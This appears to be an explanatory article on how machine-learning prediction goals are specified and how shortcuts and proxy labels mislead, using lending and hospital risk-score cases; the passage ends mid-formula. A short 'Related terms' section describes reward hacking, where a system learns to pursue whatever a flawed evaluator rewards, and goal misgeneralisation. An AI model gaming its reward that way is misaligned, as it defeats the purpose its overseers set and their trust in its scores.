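# How prediction goals in machine learning are specified, and how shortcuts satisfy them

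## What a prediction goal states and what it leaves open

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer uses past cases with known answers to work out a rule for predicting the answers in new cases. Banks use it to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and hospitals use it to identify patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Somebody first has to state the prediction goal, which specifies what quantity to predict, what information to use, and how to score a wrong answer. A model can meet that goal and still disappoint the people who commissioned it. They may have chosen the wrong quantity, or the model may get the right answers in a way nobody intended.

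### Training on past cases

Take an invented lender with records of 100,000 past loans, 10% of which the borrowers did not repay. (A loan counts as not repaid if the borrower fell 90 days behind within two years.) Each record contains features, the pieces of information that a model may use, such as the hour at which the applicant sent the form and twelve months of cash flow through their bank account. Each record also has a label, which is 1 if the borrower failed to repay and 0 otherwise. Training is a search for a rule f that turns the features x into a prediction f(x), here a probability of non-repayment. The search tries to make this average as small as possible:

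(1/N) Σ ℓ(f(x), y)

N is the number of loans, y is the label, and Σ sums the terms over all the loans. The loss function, ℓ, gives each prediction a penalty based on its label. A common choice is the squared difference, (f(x) − y)². If the rule gives 0.25 for a borrower who then fails to repay, the penalty is 0.75², or about 0.56. If that borrower repays, the penalty is 0.25², or about 0.06.

A rule that predicts 10% for every borrower has an average loss of 0.090 on these records. Suppose that 20,000 of the applications arrived between midnight and five in the morning, and that 5,000 of those borrowers failed to repay. A rule that uses only the time of application, predicting 25% for this group and 6.25% for the other 80,000, lowers the loss to 0.084. Suppose also that 20,000 borrowers, only some of whom applied at night, had run short of money in at least three of the twelve months before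 applying, and that 5,000 of them failed to repay. A rule that uses only cash flow also has a loss of 0.084.

Most loan officers would trust the cash-flow rule and dismiss the other one. The formula doesn't include that preference, because it contains only predictions and labels, not reasons why a prediction should be right. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Fairness and Machine Learning* that the squared loss is smallest for the rule that returns, for each combination of features, how often the outcome occurs among people with that combination. Any feature that sharpens those frequencies lowers the loss, whether or not it makes sense. With many features, few people share a combination, so in practice the training procedure fits a manageable kind of function, such as a weighted sum or a neural network. That choice can favour one signal over another, and training often tends to produce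 rules that are simple to learn (simplicity bias). These preferences are side effects of the method and aren't specified in the goal.

### From purpose to decision

Suppose the lender's purpose is to lend to people who can afford the loan, not to minimise an average. The outcome of interest is whether a given household can afford the repayments, which nobody observes directly. So the lender picks a target variable it can record, 90 days of arrears within two years. The label is the value of that variable for one particular loan. Training produces a learned rule from features and labels, and the rule gives a probability for a new applicant. The lender then decides whether to approve the loan, refuse it or charge more interest.

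*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they turn an organisation's goal into a prediction task. It distinguishes the prediction task, which maps features to a target variable, from the problem formulation, which connects that task to the goal. Many outcomes of interest can't be observed directly, so data scientists use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome. For instance, the cost of a patient's care has served as a proxy for the patient's need for care. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers the later steps, in which a prediction leads to an assessment (a category such as "high risk"), then to a decision, and only then to an outcome.

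Wording and intention can separate at three points on the way, and each calls for a different repair.

The target may not be what the lender wanted. A borrower who makes every payment by skipping meals has the label "repaid", and a lender who followed a perfect predictor of that label would lend to her again. Labels can also be recorded inaccurately. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) gives the example of clerks who are more lenient about deadlines with men, so that more women have "late" payments on file. A systematic difference like this between the label and the outcome of interest is called label bias.

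More data and better training do not close this kind of gap. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) stress that it can persist even when the learner has made no error as the stated goal defines it. They imagine two driving models that learn by imitating people. Model A is better than Model B at predicting how drivers position themselves on wide roads, but worse when a rare hazard appears. Because hazards make up so little of the data, Model A can get the better score while being far more dangerous.

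In other cases the target is fine but the model learns a rule that nobody intended, as with the clock. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mention a detector that was trained on pictures of cows in grassy fields and may miss a cow standing on sand. They group this with badly chosen losses because they count the choice of data as part of the stated goal. This is defensible, since the goal was incomplete if it includes the pictures, though the learned rule is at fault if the goal is only the words "detect cows". The distinction still matters for the lender, because a better definition of default would not stop the model from using the clock, and the borrower who skips meals would be no better off if the clock were deleted.

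A prediction can be correct and still not support the decision. Raji and colleagues give an example where prediction is enough: a rain forecast is sufficient for deciding whether to take an umbrella, because everyone knows what an umbrella does. Lending decisions often require more. Suppose an applicant's risk of default really is 25% on the lender's usual terms. The lender can't learn from that prediction whether smaller instalments would lower the risk to 8%, or whether a higher interest rate would raise it. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) makes the general point that if a decision affects the outcome, a model trained on outcomes under past decisions gives no reliable estimate of what would happen under a new one.

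Raji and colleagues describe two ways of choosing whom to help. The first ranks people by E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without help for someone with features X, and the second by E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the expected change that help would make. A borrower in deep trouble whom budgeting advice would not rescue comes near the top of the first list and near the bottom of the second. They do not consider the first ranking a mistake, since it reflects a concern for the worst-off and is easier to estimate. They object that organisations often make the choice by default, when they adopt a tool that somebody else built.

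### What the usual checks measure

Before using a model, the lender would normally run a held-out test. It sets aside, say, 20,000 of the loans at random, trains the model on the other 80,000, and measures the model's loss on the 20,000. This catches rules that fit the training data only by coincidence. Barocas and colleagues describe a coach who picks runners by the colour of their shoes, because the slower runners in one group happened to prefer red. Testing the rule on new runners would reveal the mistake.

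A fresh test set from the same source exposes much less, because the two parts of a random split resemble each other far more than either resembles next year's applicants. Barocas and colleagues regard this difference, called distribution shift, as a foundational problem for machine learning. The clock rule passes the test on the held-out loans because about 25% of the night applicants there also failed to repay.

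Another common measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve", which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. For the lender, it is the chance that a random unpaid loan has a higher predicted risk than a random repaid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Half of the lender's defaulters applied at night, compared with a sixth of those who repaid, so the clock rule has an AUC of 0.67. The cash-flow rule has the same AUC.

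Calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so a quarter of the people with a predicted risk of 25% should fail to repay. Both rules are perfectly calibrated on the past loans. The rule that gives everyone a predicted risk of 10% is also perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell applicants apart.

AUC is also calculated without choosing a cut-off, which a decision usually needs. Raji and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital alert with a reported AUC above 0.80. When outside researchers evaluated it, the tool missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and flagged too many without it, and staff came to distrust the alerts. These results may reflect differences between patient groups as well as a poorly placed cut-off, but they still show that a good AUC is little guide to how an alert will perform on a ward.

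### Shortcuts

Suppose the lender's night-time pattern arose because late-night television adverts for quick cash drew in people who were already in trouble that their bank accounts did not yet show. The adverts then stop, and night and day applicants now both default at a rate of 10%. Nothing else changes.

| Rule | Loss, past loans | AUC, past loans | Loss, new loans | AUC, new loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
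| 10% for everyone | 0.090 | 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| Hour of application | 0.084 | 0.67 | 0.096 | 0.50 |
| Cash flow | 0.084 | 0.67 | 0.084 | 0.67 |

The clock rule now does worse than treating everyone alike. It fits the informal definition of a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020): a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than guessing once the positions changed. Shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit the original pictures equally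 well. People expect the network to use shape, but as Geirhos and colleagues point out, it cannot infer that expectation from the training data.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines shortcut learning formally. It splits the input into a core feature and a spurious one. The spurious feature adds information about the target beyond what the core feature provides during training, but adds none in deployment. A model has learned a shortcut if it relies on the spurious feature. In the lender's case, among past borrowers with identical cash flow, those who applied at night defaulted more often, but among new borrowers they do not. Training picks up the spurious feature even when a good one is available, because cash flow and application time together predict defaults on the past loans better than cash flow alone.

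Nobody can check this definition against past records, because half of it concerns the future. Tanaka and colleagues avoided this difficulty by studying a case where they could create the change themselves. Their models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a mathematical problem, and stretching the problem's numerical values does not affect how some algorithms behave. A model with access to all the features scored 0.85 on ordinary test problems (where 1 is perfect) and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching leaves unchanged scored 0.45 on both. Someone using only an ordinary held-out test would have chosen the first model, even though it did worse on the stretched problems. A lender cannot alter its applicants in this way to run a similar test.

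The formal definition is narrower than the ordinary complaint about shortcuts, which also covers signals that keep working. Barocas and colleagues vary their example so that the only shoe supplier makes small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with larger feet are faster. Colour then predicts speed for as long as the supplier keeps its range, but choosing a team by shoe colour still looks foolish. Even if the night-time pattern had been permanent, the lender could have objected to using the time of application for the same reason, and also because applicants who heard about it would wait until morning. In its wider sense, a shortcut is any predictive signal that meets the stated target on the available data but is not the basis for prediction that the designers intended.

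Shortcuts have no settled formal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three meanings in use: a signal that fails when the data change, one with no causal link to the label, and one that small deliberate changes can disrupt. Their own definition compares two features by how a model treats pairs of cases on which the features disagree. It is so broad that, as they prove, if a fully correct feature exists, any model that is right some of the time but not always has at least one shortcut.

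### Related terms

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It resembles the wrong-target failure, but adds that pressure on the measure makes matters worse. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) connects the law to training, where a measure is the target by definition. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the gap between goal and measure becomes extreme. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption of statistical independence behind earlier results and found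 that this changes little when extremes are rare in both the goal and the gap.

Reward hacking occurs when a system that learns from rewards earns a high score without doing the intended task. This too is closest to the wrong target, because the score measures the intended task imperfectly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how repeated training against a flawed evaluator can turn a local shortcut into a general pattern of pursuing whatever the evaluator rewards. A loan model trained on a fixed table of old loans has no comparable way to develop this pattern.

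*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the loss function matches what the programmers intend, so the wrong-target failure is a failure of outer alignment. Inner alignment applies to a model that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches for ways to achieve some objective. Such a model is inner aligned if its objective matches the loss function. A failure of inner alignment is only analogous to the unintended rule, because a model can learn an unintended rule without being an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues note that image classifiers are not, in general, optimizers of this kind. An ordinary loan model is not one either.

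The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar division between goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. Its example of misgeneralisation is an AI agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. None of these terms covers a correct prediction that does not support the decision, such as an accurate 25% that does not help the lender decide about smaller instalments.

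## How a lender's purpose becomes a variable to predict

The hypothetical lender defines default as 90 days of arrears within two years. Small changes to this definition can make the same payment history count as a failure instead of a success.

Three of the lender's borrowers each received £1,000, to repay in twelve monthly instalments of £100. A teacher replaced a broken boiler and paid every instalment comfortably. A warehouse worker cleared her rent arrears and skipped meals to make the payments. Twice, when she couldn't find the next instalment, the lender replaced her loan with a new one, which each time gave her a month's grace and added £200 in charges. She was never late, and paid £1,600 in all. A decorator repaired his van, which let him take on £3,000 of work he would otherwise have lost. Eight months in, a client paid him late and he fell 100 days behind. He then repaid everything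 he owed, plus £100 in late fees.

| Borrower | Label | Lender's profit | Household, compared with no loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Repaid | £200 | Slightly better off |
| Warehouse worker | Repaid | £600 | Worse off |
| Decorator | Not repaid | £300 | Much better off |

Profit here is the money received minus the money lent, ignoring the lender's own costs. By the default label, the teacher and the warehouse worker tie for first and the decorator comes last. By profit, the warehouse worker comes first and the teacher last. By borrower welfare, the decorator comes first and the warehouse worker last.

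The labels also depend on how the lender defines default. If default means 120 days of arrears, the decorator counts as having repaid. He also counts as having repaid if the lender looks only at the first six months, because his trouble began later. If a refinanced loan counts as a failure, the warehouse worker has defaulted. Forced collection can also change the label. If the lender could take instalments straight from the decorator's bank account, and did so the day before his rent was due, he would repay the loan on time but pay his rent late.

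A label also describes only how one loan turned out on its particular terms. The teacher's repayments of £100 a month are weak evidence about whether she could repay £500 a month, or the same £1,000 loan at three times the price.

How a lender counts refinancing can matter more than the number of days overdue it uses to define default. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues studied a high-cost British lender in a 2018 first draft of *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*. The lender's first loans averaged about £290 over five and a half months, at an annual rate of 663%. Of these loans, 35% ended in default, 44% led to a "top-up", in which the customer borrows back up to the original amount, and 21% were repaid without one. The lender's success rate is 65% if a top-up counts as repayment and 21% if it doesn't.

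American payday loans, small loans due in full on the borrower's next payday, show the same pattern. The Consumer Federation of America (2015) cites a federal analysis in which more than 80% of payday loans were followed by another within 14 days, and half belonged to a series of at least ten. If a borrower defaults on the tenth loan of such a series, a table with one row per loan shows nine successes and one failure.

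### From "lead quality" to a credit score

The invented lender chose its target in a single step. In a real company the target can emerge from a series of substitutions, and Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe one from the inside. One of them spent six months of 2017 working as a data scientist at a multi-billion-dollar American e-commerce and media company. The fieldwork produced more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. (All the names in the study are pseudonyms.)

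The project belonged to a subsidiary, CarCorp, which collects the details of people who want to finance a car but have low credit scores or short credit histories. It sells these details, called leads, to car dealers. The project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some colleagues judged quality by the person's salary, others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, so quality came to mean financeability, or how likely the person was to get finance. Dealers have different approval processes, and one may finance someone another turns away, so the task became matching each lead with the dealer most likely to approve it.

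To match leads with dealers, CarCorp needed to know which leads dealers had approved in the past. It handled close to two million leads in 2017, but few dealers reported their decisions because they had little to gain by it. The data scientists said that matching was impossible without this information and told the business team to start collecting it. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

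Credit scores were an obvious candidate, since dealers rely on them heavily. US law barred CarCorp from getting exact scores from a credit bureau without each person's consent, and people had no reason to consent when CarCorp wasn't lending to them. But CarCorp had approximate scores for about 100,000 leads, roughly a tenth of the total. When analysts added these as a feature, their predictions of financeability improved. The business team then asked whether machine learning could predict the scores of everyone else, which made the credit score a target as well as a feature.

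CarCorp's suppliers gave approximate scores in different ranges. One might use 476–525 where another used 451–500, and a model can't treat overlapping ranges as separate classes. Based on market research and conventional wisdom in the trade, the business analysts believed that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of approval, so they suggested using only two classes, above and below 500. Ranges such as 376–425 and 401–450 could then both go into the lower class, but 476–525 included scores on both sides of 500, and a great many leads fell in that range. The project's data scientist tried several ways to separate these leads, and his best models did slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data by zip code didn't help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but couldn't tell whether it would help without buying it first, and decided against it. The project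 stopped two months later.

The data scientist blamed the data, while a business analyst blamed the population. The analyst said that people have good credit for roughly one reason, which is that they have a steady income and pay their bills, but can have bad credit for thousands of reasons, most of which no record captures. Passi and Barocas point out that this explains why it is hard to sort people around a score of 500. It is unrelated to the original difficulty of deciding what makes a good lead.

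Each substitution made sense when the teams made it, but the last one changed who stood to benefit. Matching would send somebody with a score of 480 to the dealer most likely to approve them, whereas under the cut-off CarCorp might never pass that person on, even if dealers had financed similar people before. Neither version addressed whether the buyer could afford the car. Matching would also reproduce the dealers' existing preferences, including any prejudices, while the cut-off might lead dealers to consider people they usually ignored, so Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was fairer. The staff chose on practical grounds, such as cost and available data, and never openly debated the ethics of the choice.

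This was only one project, and it was abandoned, but Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several others at the company. A held-out test would not have exposed the problem, because it would have compared predicted scores with recorded ones.

### Default and profit at a high-cost lender

CarCorp never learned what its choice of target would have cost, but *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021, published version) estimates the cost of such a choice at the British lender with the top-ups. The lender's employees, called loan examiners, decide whether to approve each first-time applicant. The lender wants long-run profit, which is everything a customer pays minus everything the customer receives, over the first loan and all later ones. Measuring that takes one to two years, which the lender thought too long to wait before judging an examiner, so it paid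 bonuses that rose with the number of loans and fell with defaults. Default was a loose substitute for profit. Repayment of the first loan explained only about 25% of the variation in long-run profit, while the number of loans a customer took explained 41%.

Dobbie and colleagues wanted to know whether examiners held some groups to a higher standard. Average profits per group can't settle this, since most approved applicants are nowhere near the borderline. The branches, however, assigned applicants to examiners by rotation, so examiners in the same branch saw similar people and approved different shares of them. (Immigrants went to an examiner of the same background.)

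Suppose a strict examiner lends to 60 out of 100 applicants, and a lenient one lends to 70 out of 100 similar applicants. If the lenient examiner's group brings in £3,000 more profit, the ten extra borrowers brought in £300 each on average. These ten are the borderline cases, provided that the lenient examiner would also have approved the strict examiner's sixty. If examiners apply the same profit standard to everyone, borderline immigrants and borderline natives should be equally profitable. If borderline immigrants are more profitable, the examiners have been holding immigrants to a higher standard.

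Borderline immigrant applicants yielded £570 more in long-run profit than borderline native-born applicants, nearly four times as much. Borderline older applicants yielded £347 more than borderline younger ones, more than twice as much. Profit did not differ significantly between borderline men and women.

When bias was measured by default on the first loan, no difference between groups was statistically significant. In the 2018 draft, which covers 45,687 applications and 254 examiners, borderline immigrants were 2.5 percentage points less likely to default than natives, and borderline older applicants were 14.5 points less likely to default than younger ones. The age gap is large, so its lack of significance looks more like the result of an imprecise estimate than evidence of equal treatment.

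The behaviour of stricter examiners is better evidence that the bonus was to blame. In the draft, Dobbie and colleagues ranked examiners by leniency and compared the most lenient fifth with the next fifth. The second group rejected 8.5 percentage points more applicants and had a default rate 2.3 points lower, but earned £29 less per applicant. Rejecting the same share by predicted profit would have earned £38 more. The stricter examiners were turning away likely defaulters, many of whom would have been profitable for the firm. Immigrant and older applicants were more likely to be rejected this way, because they were more likely to default early than others with the same expected long-run profit. Simple prejudice is a less likely explanation for the treatment of immigrants, because their examiners usually shared their background.

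Dobbie and colleagues then trained a model to predict long-run profit. Since nobody knows how rejected applicants would have repaid, they started with the people whom the most lenient examiners had approved, and calculated what would have happened if the model had rejected some of them. They estimated in the published paper that the lender would earn about 61% more per applicant if the model made the borderline decisions, and over 21% more if it made all of them. Using the model would also remove the bias against immigrants and older people. The draft had put the gain across all applicants at 30%, so the exact size is somewhat uncertain. The draft's calculation also assumed that the model was right about people who never took a loan.

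The lender would clearly have been better off with the profit target. Its customers may not have been, because much of the profit came from repeated top-ups at interest rates of around 600%. Among the three invented borrowers, a profit target favours the warehouse worker. Dobbie and colleagues say that the effects of high-cost credit on borrowers' welfare are largely unknown, and they don't estimate them. In their study, "bias" means that the firm passed up profit on some groups, so an immigrant whom an examiner wrongly refused by that standard may have lost a useful loan or avoided a ruinous one.

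### Ability to repay and ability to collect

In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US federal agency for consumer finance, tried to make lenders consider the borrower's side by issuing a rule on payday loans and similar products. The rule, codified in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Underwriting* (2018), made it an unfair and abusive practice to offer these loans without reasonably determining that borrowers could repay them on the agreed terms. Under the detailed requirements, in the CFPB's *§ 1041.5 Ability-to-repay determination required* (2019), lenders had to account for basic living expenses, meaning the goods and services people need to stay healthy, look after their dependants and keep earning.

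Suppose the warehouse worker takes home £1,500 a month, pays £900 towards rent and debts, and needs £550 for food, heating and travel. That leaves £50 for a £100 instalment, so she can't afford the loan on any such test, even though the lender receives its £100 every month.

In *CFPB Payday, Car Title Proposal Reduces Debt Trap Lending, Needs Strengthening*, the Center for Responsible Lending objected that payday lenders could take money directly from borrowers' accounts whether or not the borrowers could afford it. When the CFPB moved to drop the ability-to-repay requirement, Alex Horowitz of the Pew Charitable Trusts said the new proposal relied on a lender's ability to withdraw money from an account and not on the person's ability to repay (CU Times, *Dems, Consumer Groups Blast New CFPB Proposed Payday Rule Changes*, 2019).

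A borrower's ability to repay and a lender's ability to collect are different prediction targets. A model trained on collected payments will favour people whose accounts have enough money on the due date. The CFPB's announcement of its original proposal, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Proposes Rule to End Payday Debt Traps*, says that people who can't afford a payment default, borrow again, or go without things like rent, food and medical care. Of these outcomes, only default is sure to appear in a default label.

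However, ability to repay isn't the same as welfare. The decorator gained more than any other borrower, but he might have failed the test if the lender had foreseen his late invoice, because he couldn't repay on the agreed terms.

Lenders never had to comply with the requirement. The CFPB postponed the compliance date and then revoked the requirement in *Payday, Vehicle Title, and Certain High-Cost Installment Loans* (2020). It withdrew its earlier findings that borrowers could not reasonably avoid the harm and did not understand the risks. It also concluded that even if the harm were unavoidable, the benefits to consumers and competition would outweigh it. The revocation left the distinction between repaying and collecting intact. The disagreement was over whether lenders should have to check affordability or could leave that judgement to borrowers.

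The 2020 decision kept separate limits on how lenders withdraw payments from accounts. These were due to take effect on March 30, 2025, but two days earlier the CFPB announced that it would not prioritise enforcing them (National Law Review, *CFPB Plans Limited Enforcement of Payday Lending Rule*, 2025). By July 2026 the agency was planning a proposal to reconsider these limits too (National Law Review, *CFPB's 2026 Regulatory Agenda Tees Up Long-Awaited NPRM to Reconsider Payday Lending*, 2026).

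### The case for a simple default target

A lender could still reasonably choose 90 days of arrears as the target. Two people with the same payment record will agree on whether it happened, whereas CarCorp's staff could not agree on quality. Default often hurts the borrower as well as the lender, through penalty fees or the loss of a car. A target that tracks welfare more closely may be impossible to record, because the lender won't see that the warehouse worker skipped meals, and an estimate of her living costs is partly guesswork.

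Clarity is a weaker argument than it seems, though. "A credit score above 500" is clear, but it described a good lead poorly. A definition of default is clear only if its treatment of refinancing is clear. At the British lender, that treatment determines the label for 44% of first loans.

Some uses require an outcome that is known quickly. The British lender couldn't wait two years to pay its examiners' bonuses, and default on a loan of under six months is known much sooner. Training a model doesn't require such a quick outcome, because the lender could use loans from two or three years ago, whose long-run profit is already known. Dobbie and colleagues did roughly this. The drawback is that customers from those years may resemble new applicants less closely.

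The best argument for using default as the label is probably that outsiders can audit it. A regulator can recompute default from payment dates, whereas a test of affordability depends on estimates of what a household needs to spend. Profit is harder to audit than default but easier than affordability. Cash in minus cash out is easy to check, but a lender that also deducts staff costs or discounts future payments has more discretion over the result. Lenders can still influence the default label. A lender that refinances struggling borrowers on day 85 will report few defaults at 90 days, and an auditor who sees only the labels will find nothing wrong.

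So the target works best for a one-off loan repaid in instalments, where the lender profits if the borrower repays and loses money otherwise. It works badly where most of the income comes from repeat borrowing, or where the lender can withdraw payment from the borrower's account before the rent is due. The invented lender's definition is adequate for the teacher, but it would have to at least record the two refinancings to distinguish her from the warehouse worker.

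## Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

The hypothetical lender could use its own files to improve its label, because they recorded that it had refinanced the warehouse worker's loan twice. A hospital often has more trouble doing this, because its records list the care that patients received but not the care they needed and never sought. A model can predict those records accurately and still be wrong about who needs help most.

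*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-known case, a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The help is expensive, so health systems try to reserve it for the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, tools of this type were applied to about 200 million Americans a year. Researchers rarely get to see how such products work, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the score's inputs, predictions and target, as well as the patients' medical records.

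### Same score, different health

Health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest need for care would benefit most from the programme, so need was the outcome of interest. The target variable, however, was a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The manufacturer deliberately left out race.

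Obermeyer and colleagues studied insured patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these patients, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it asked their doctor to consider enrolling them.

Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups would have been about equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. Based on earlier medical studies, the gap in blood pressure alone implied a 7.6% difference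 in the death rate, and the gap in blood sugar implied a 30% difference.

To estimate how many places in the programme the disparity affected, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They repeatedly swapped a White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the disparity, but a better model wouldn't necessarily achieve it, because the swaps used illnesses from the year being forecast, which no model could know in advance.

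### Accurate about spending

The score did very well at its stated task. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 on average, and White patients with that score cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Write R for the score, C for cost, H for the number of chronic conditions, and B and W for the two groups. Then, at high scores,

E[C | R, B] ≈ E[C | R, W], but E[H | R, B] > E[H | R, W]

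The left-hand part means that Black and White patients with the same score have roughly the same average cost, and the right-hand part means that the Black patients have more illnesses. An auditor who compared the predictions with the labels would have found almost nothing wrong. Mullainathan (2021), who co-wrote the study, wrote in slides for a talk that where the algorithm goes right is a clue to where it goes wrong.

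Both can be true because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Among people with the same specific conditions, the gap was $1,144. Across all patients, Black patients cost 12% more on average ($8,442 a year against $7,540), but they had nearly 60% more chronic conditions (1.90 against 1.20). Health systems also spent less on specialists and planned hospital surgery for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

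Lack of insurance can't explain the gap, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty is partly responsible, because patients may have no transport to the clinic or be unable to take time off work. They also point to discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system. In one randomised trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. They can't separate these causes with their own data, but each one reduces spending without making patients healthier, which distorts the label.

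*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) defines bias in a proxy using the best possible predictor of that proxy from group membership and all other features. The proxy is biased if people from different groups with the same prediction differ, on average, in the true outcome. The paper also gives a causal definition for cases where the true outcome influences the proxy, as illness influences spending. Under that definition, the proxy is unbiased if it doesn't depend on group among people with the same true outcome. The $1,801 gap is evidence that spending is biased by this definition, if the number of chronic conditions is a fair measure of illness.

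A developer trying to make a model fairer might fit a separate model for each group to predict its costs as accurately as possible. Mhasawade and colleagues point out that when the proxy is biased, this can directly introduce unfairness in the outcome that matters. Predicting a group's spending more accurately also means reproducing more accurately the effects of whatever held that spending down.

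### When cost is the right target

For some purposes, cost is the right thing to predict. An insurer setting next year's premiums needs to know how much it will spend. If poor access keeps a patient from getting $1,800 of care, the insurer doesn't spend that money, so a forecast based on need would be too high. The same score could therefore be useful to the finance department even if it works badly for the nurses.

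The manufacturer also had reasons to choose patients by cost. Insurers already had good data on it, sicker people usually cost more, and the programme was partly meant to save money. Predicting cost was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools.

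But total cost is a doubtful target even for a hospital that only wants to save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management increases spending on primary care and help at home, and saves money by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. It can save little on a patient whose large, predictable bill is for unavoidable treatment. The hospital would do better to predict avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

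Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the choice of label matters by training three new models in the same way, each on a different label. They trained on two-thirds of the data, tested on the rest, and again left out race. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% by risk.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
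|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, and Obermeyer and colleagues describe all three as reasonably good at predicting all three outcomes. That description is fair for avoidable costs but perhaps generous for chronic conditions, where the best model captured about 40% more than the cost model. The biggest change was in who would get help, as the Black share of the high-risk group nearly doubled when the label changed from total cost to chronic conditions, with the same patients, features and training method.

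Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and could have corrected the score, but they corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, which isn't significantly different. If it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 26.9%.

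The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was likely because the new label included health and the researchers measured bias by counting illnesses. But they had kept the old features and training process, so most of the original gap must have come from the label.

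### What a recorded diagnosis measures

Replacing cost with diagnosed conditions doesn't fully solve the problem, because a diagnosis also depends on access to care. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, had already warned that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly. Their example was a model that predicted strokes from patients' medical records. Its strongest predictors included an earlier stroke and cardiovascular disease, as expected, but also accidental injury, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy and sinusitis.

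A blocked nose doesn't plausibly cause strokes. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, explain such predictors as signs of heavy use of health care. Someone who sees a doctor about sinusitis is probably also more likely to see one about a numb arm. The model's label was a recorded stroke, and a stroke gets into the record only if the patient seeks care and a doctor recognises it. Leaving aside false diagnoses,

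P(recorded stroke) = P(stroke) × P(seeks care, given a stroke) × P(doctor diagnoses it, given that the patient seeks care)

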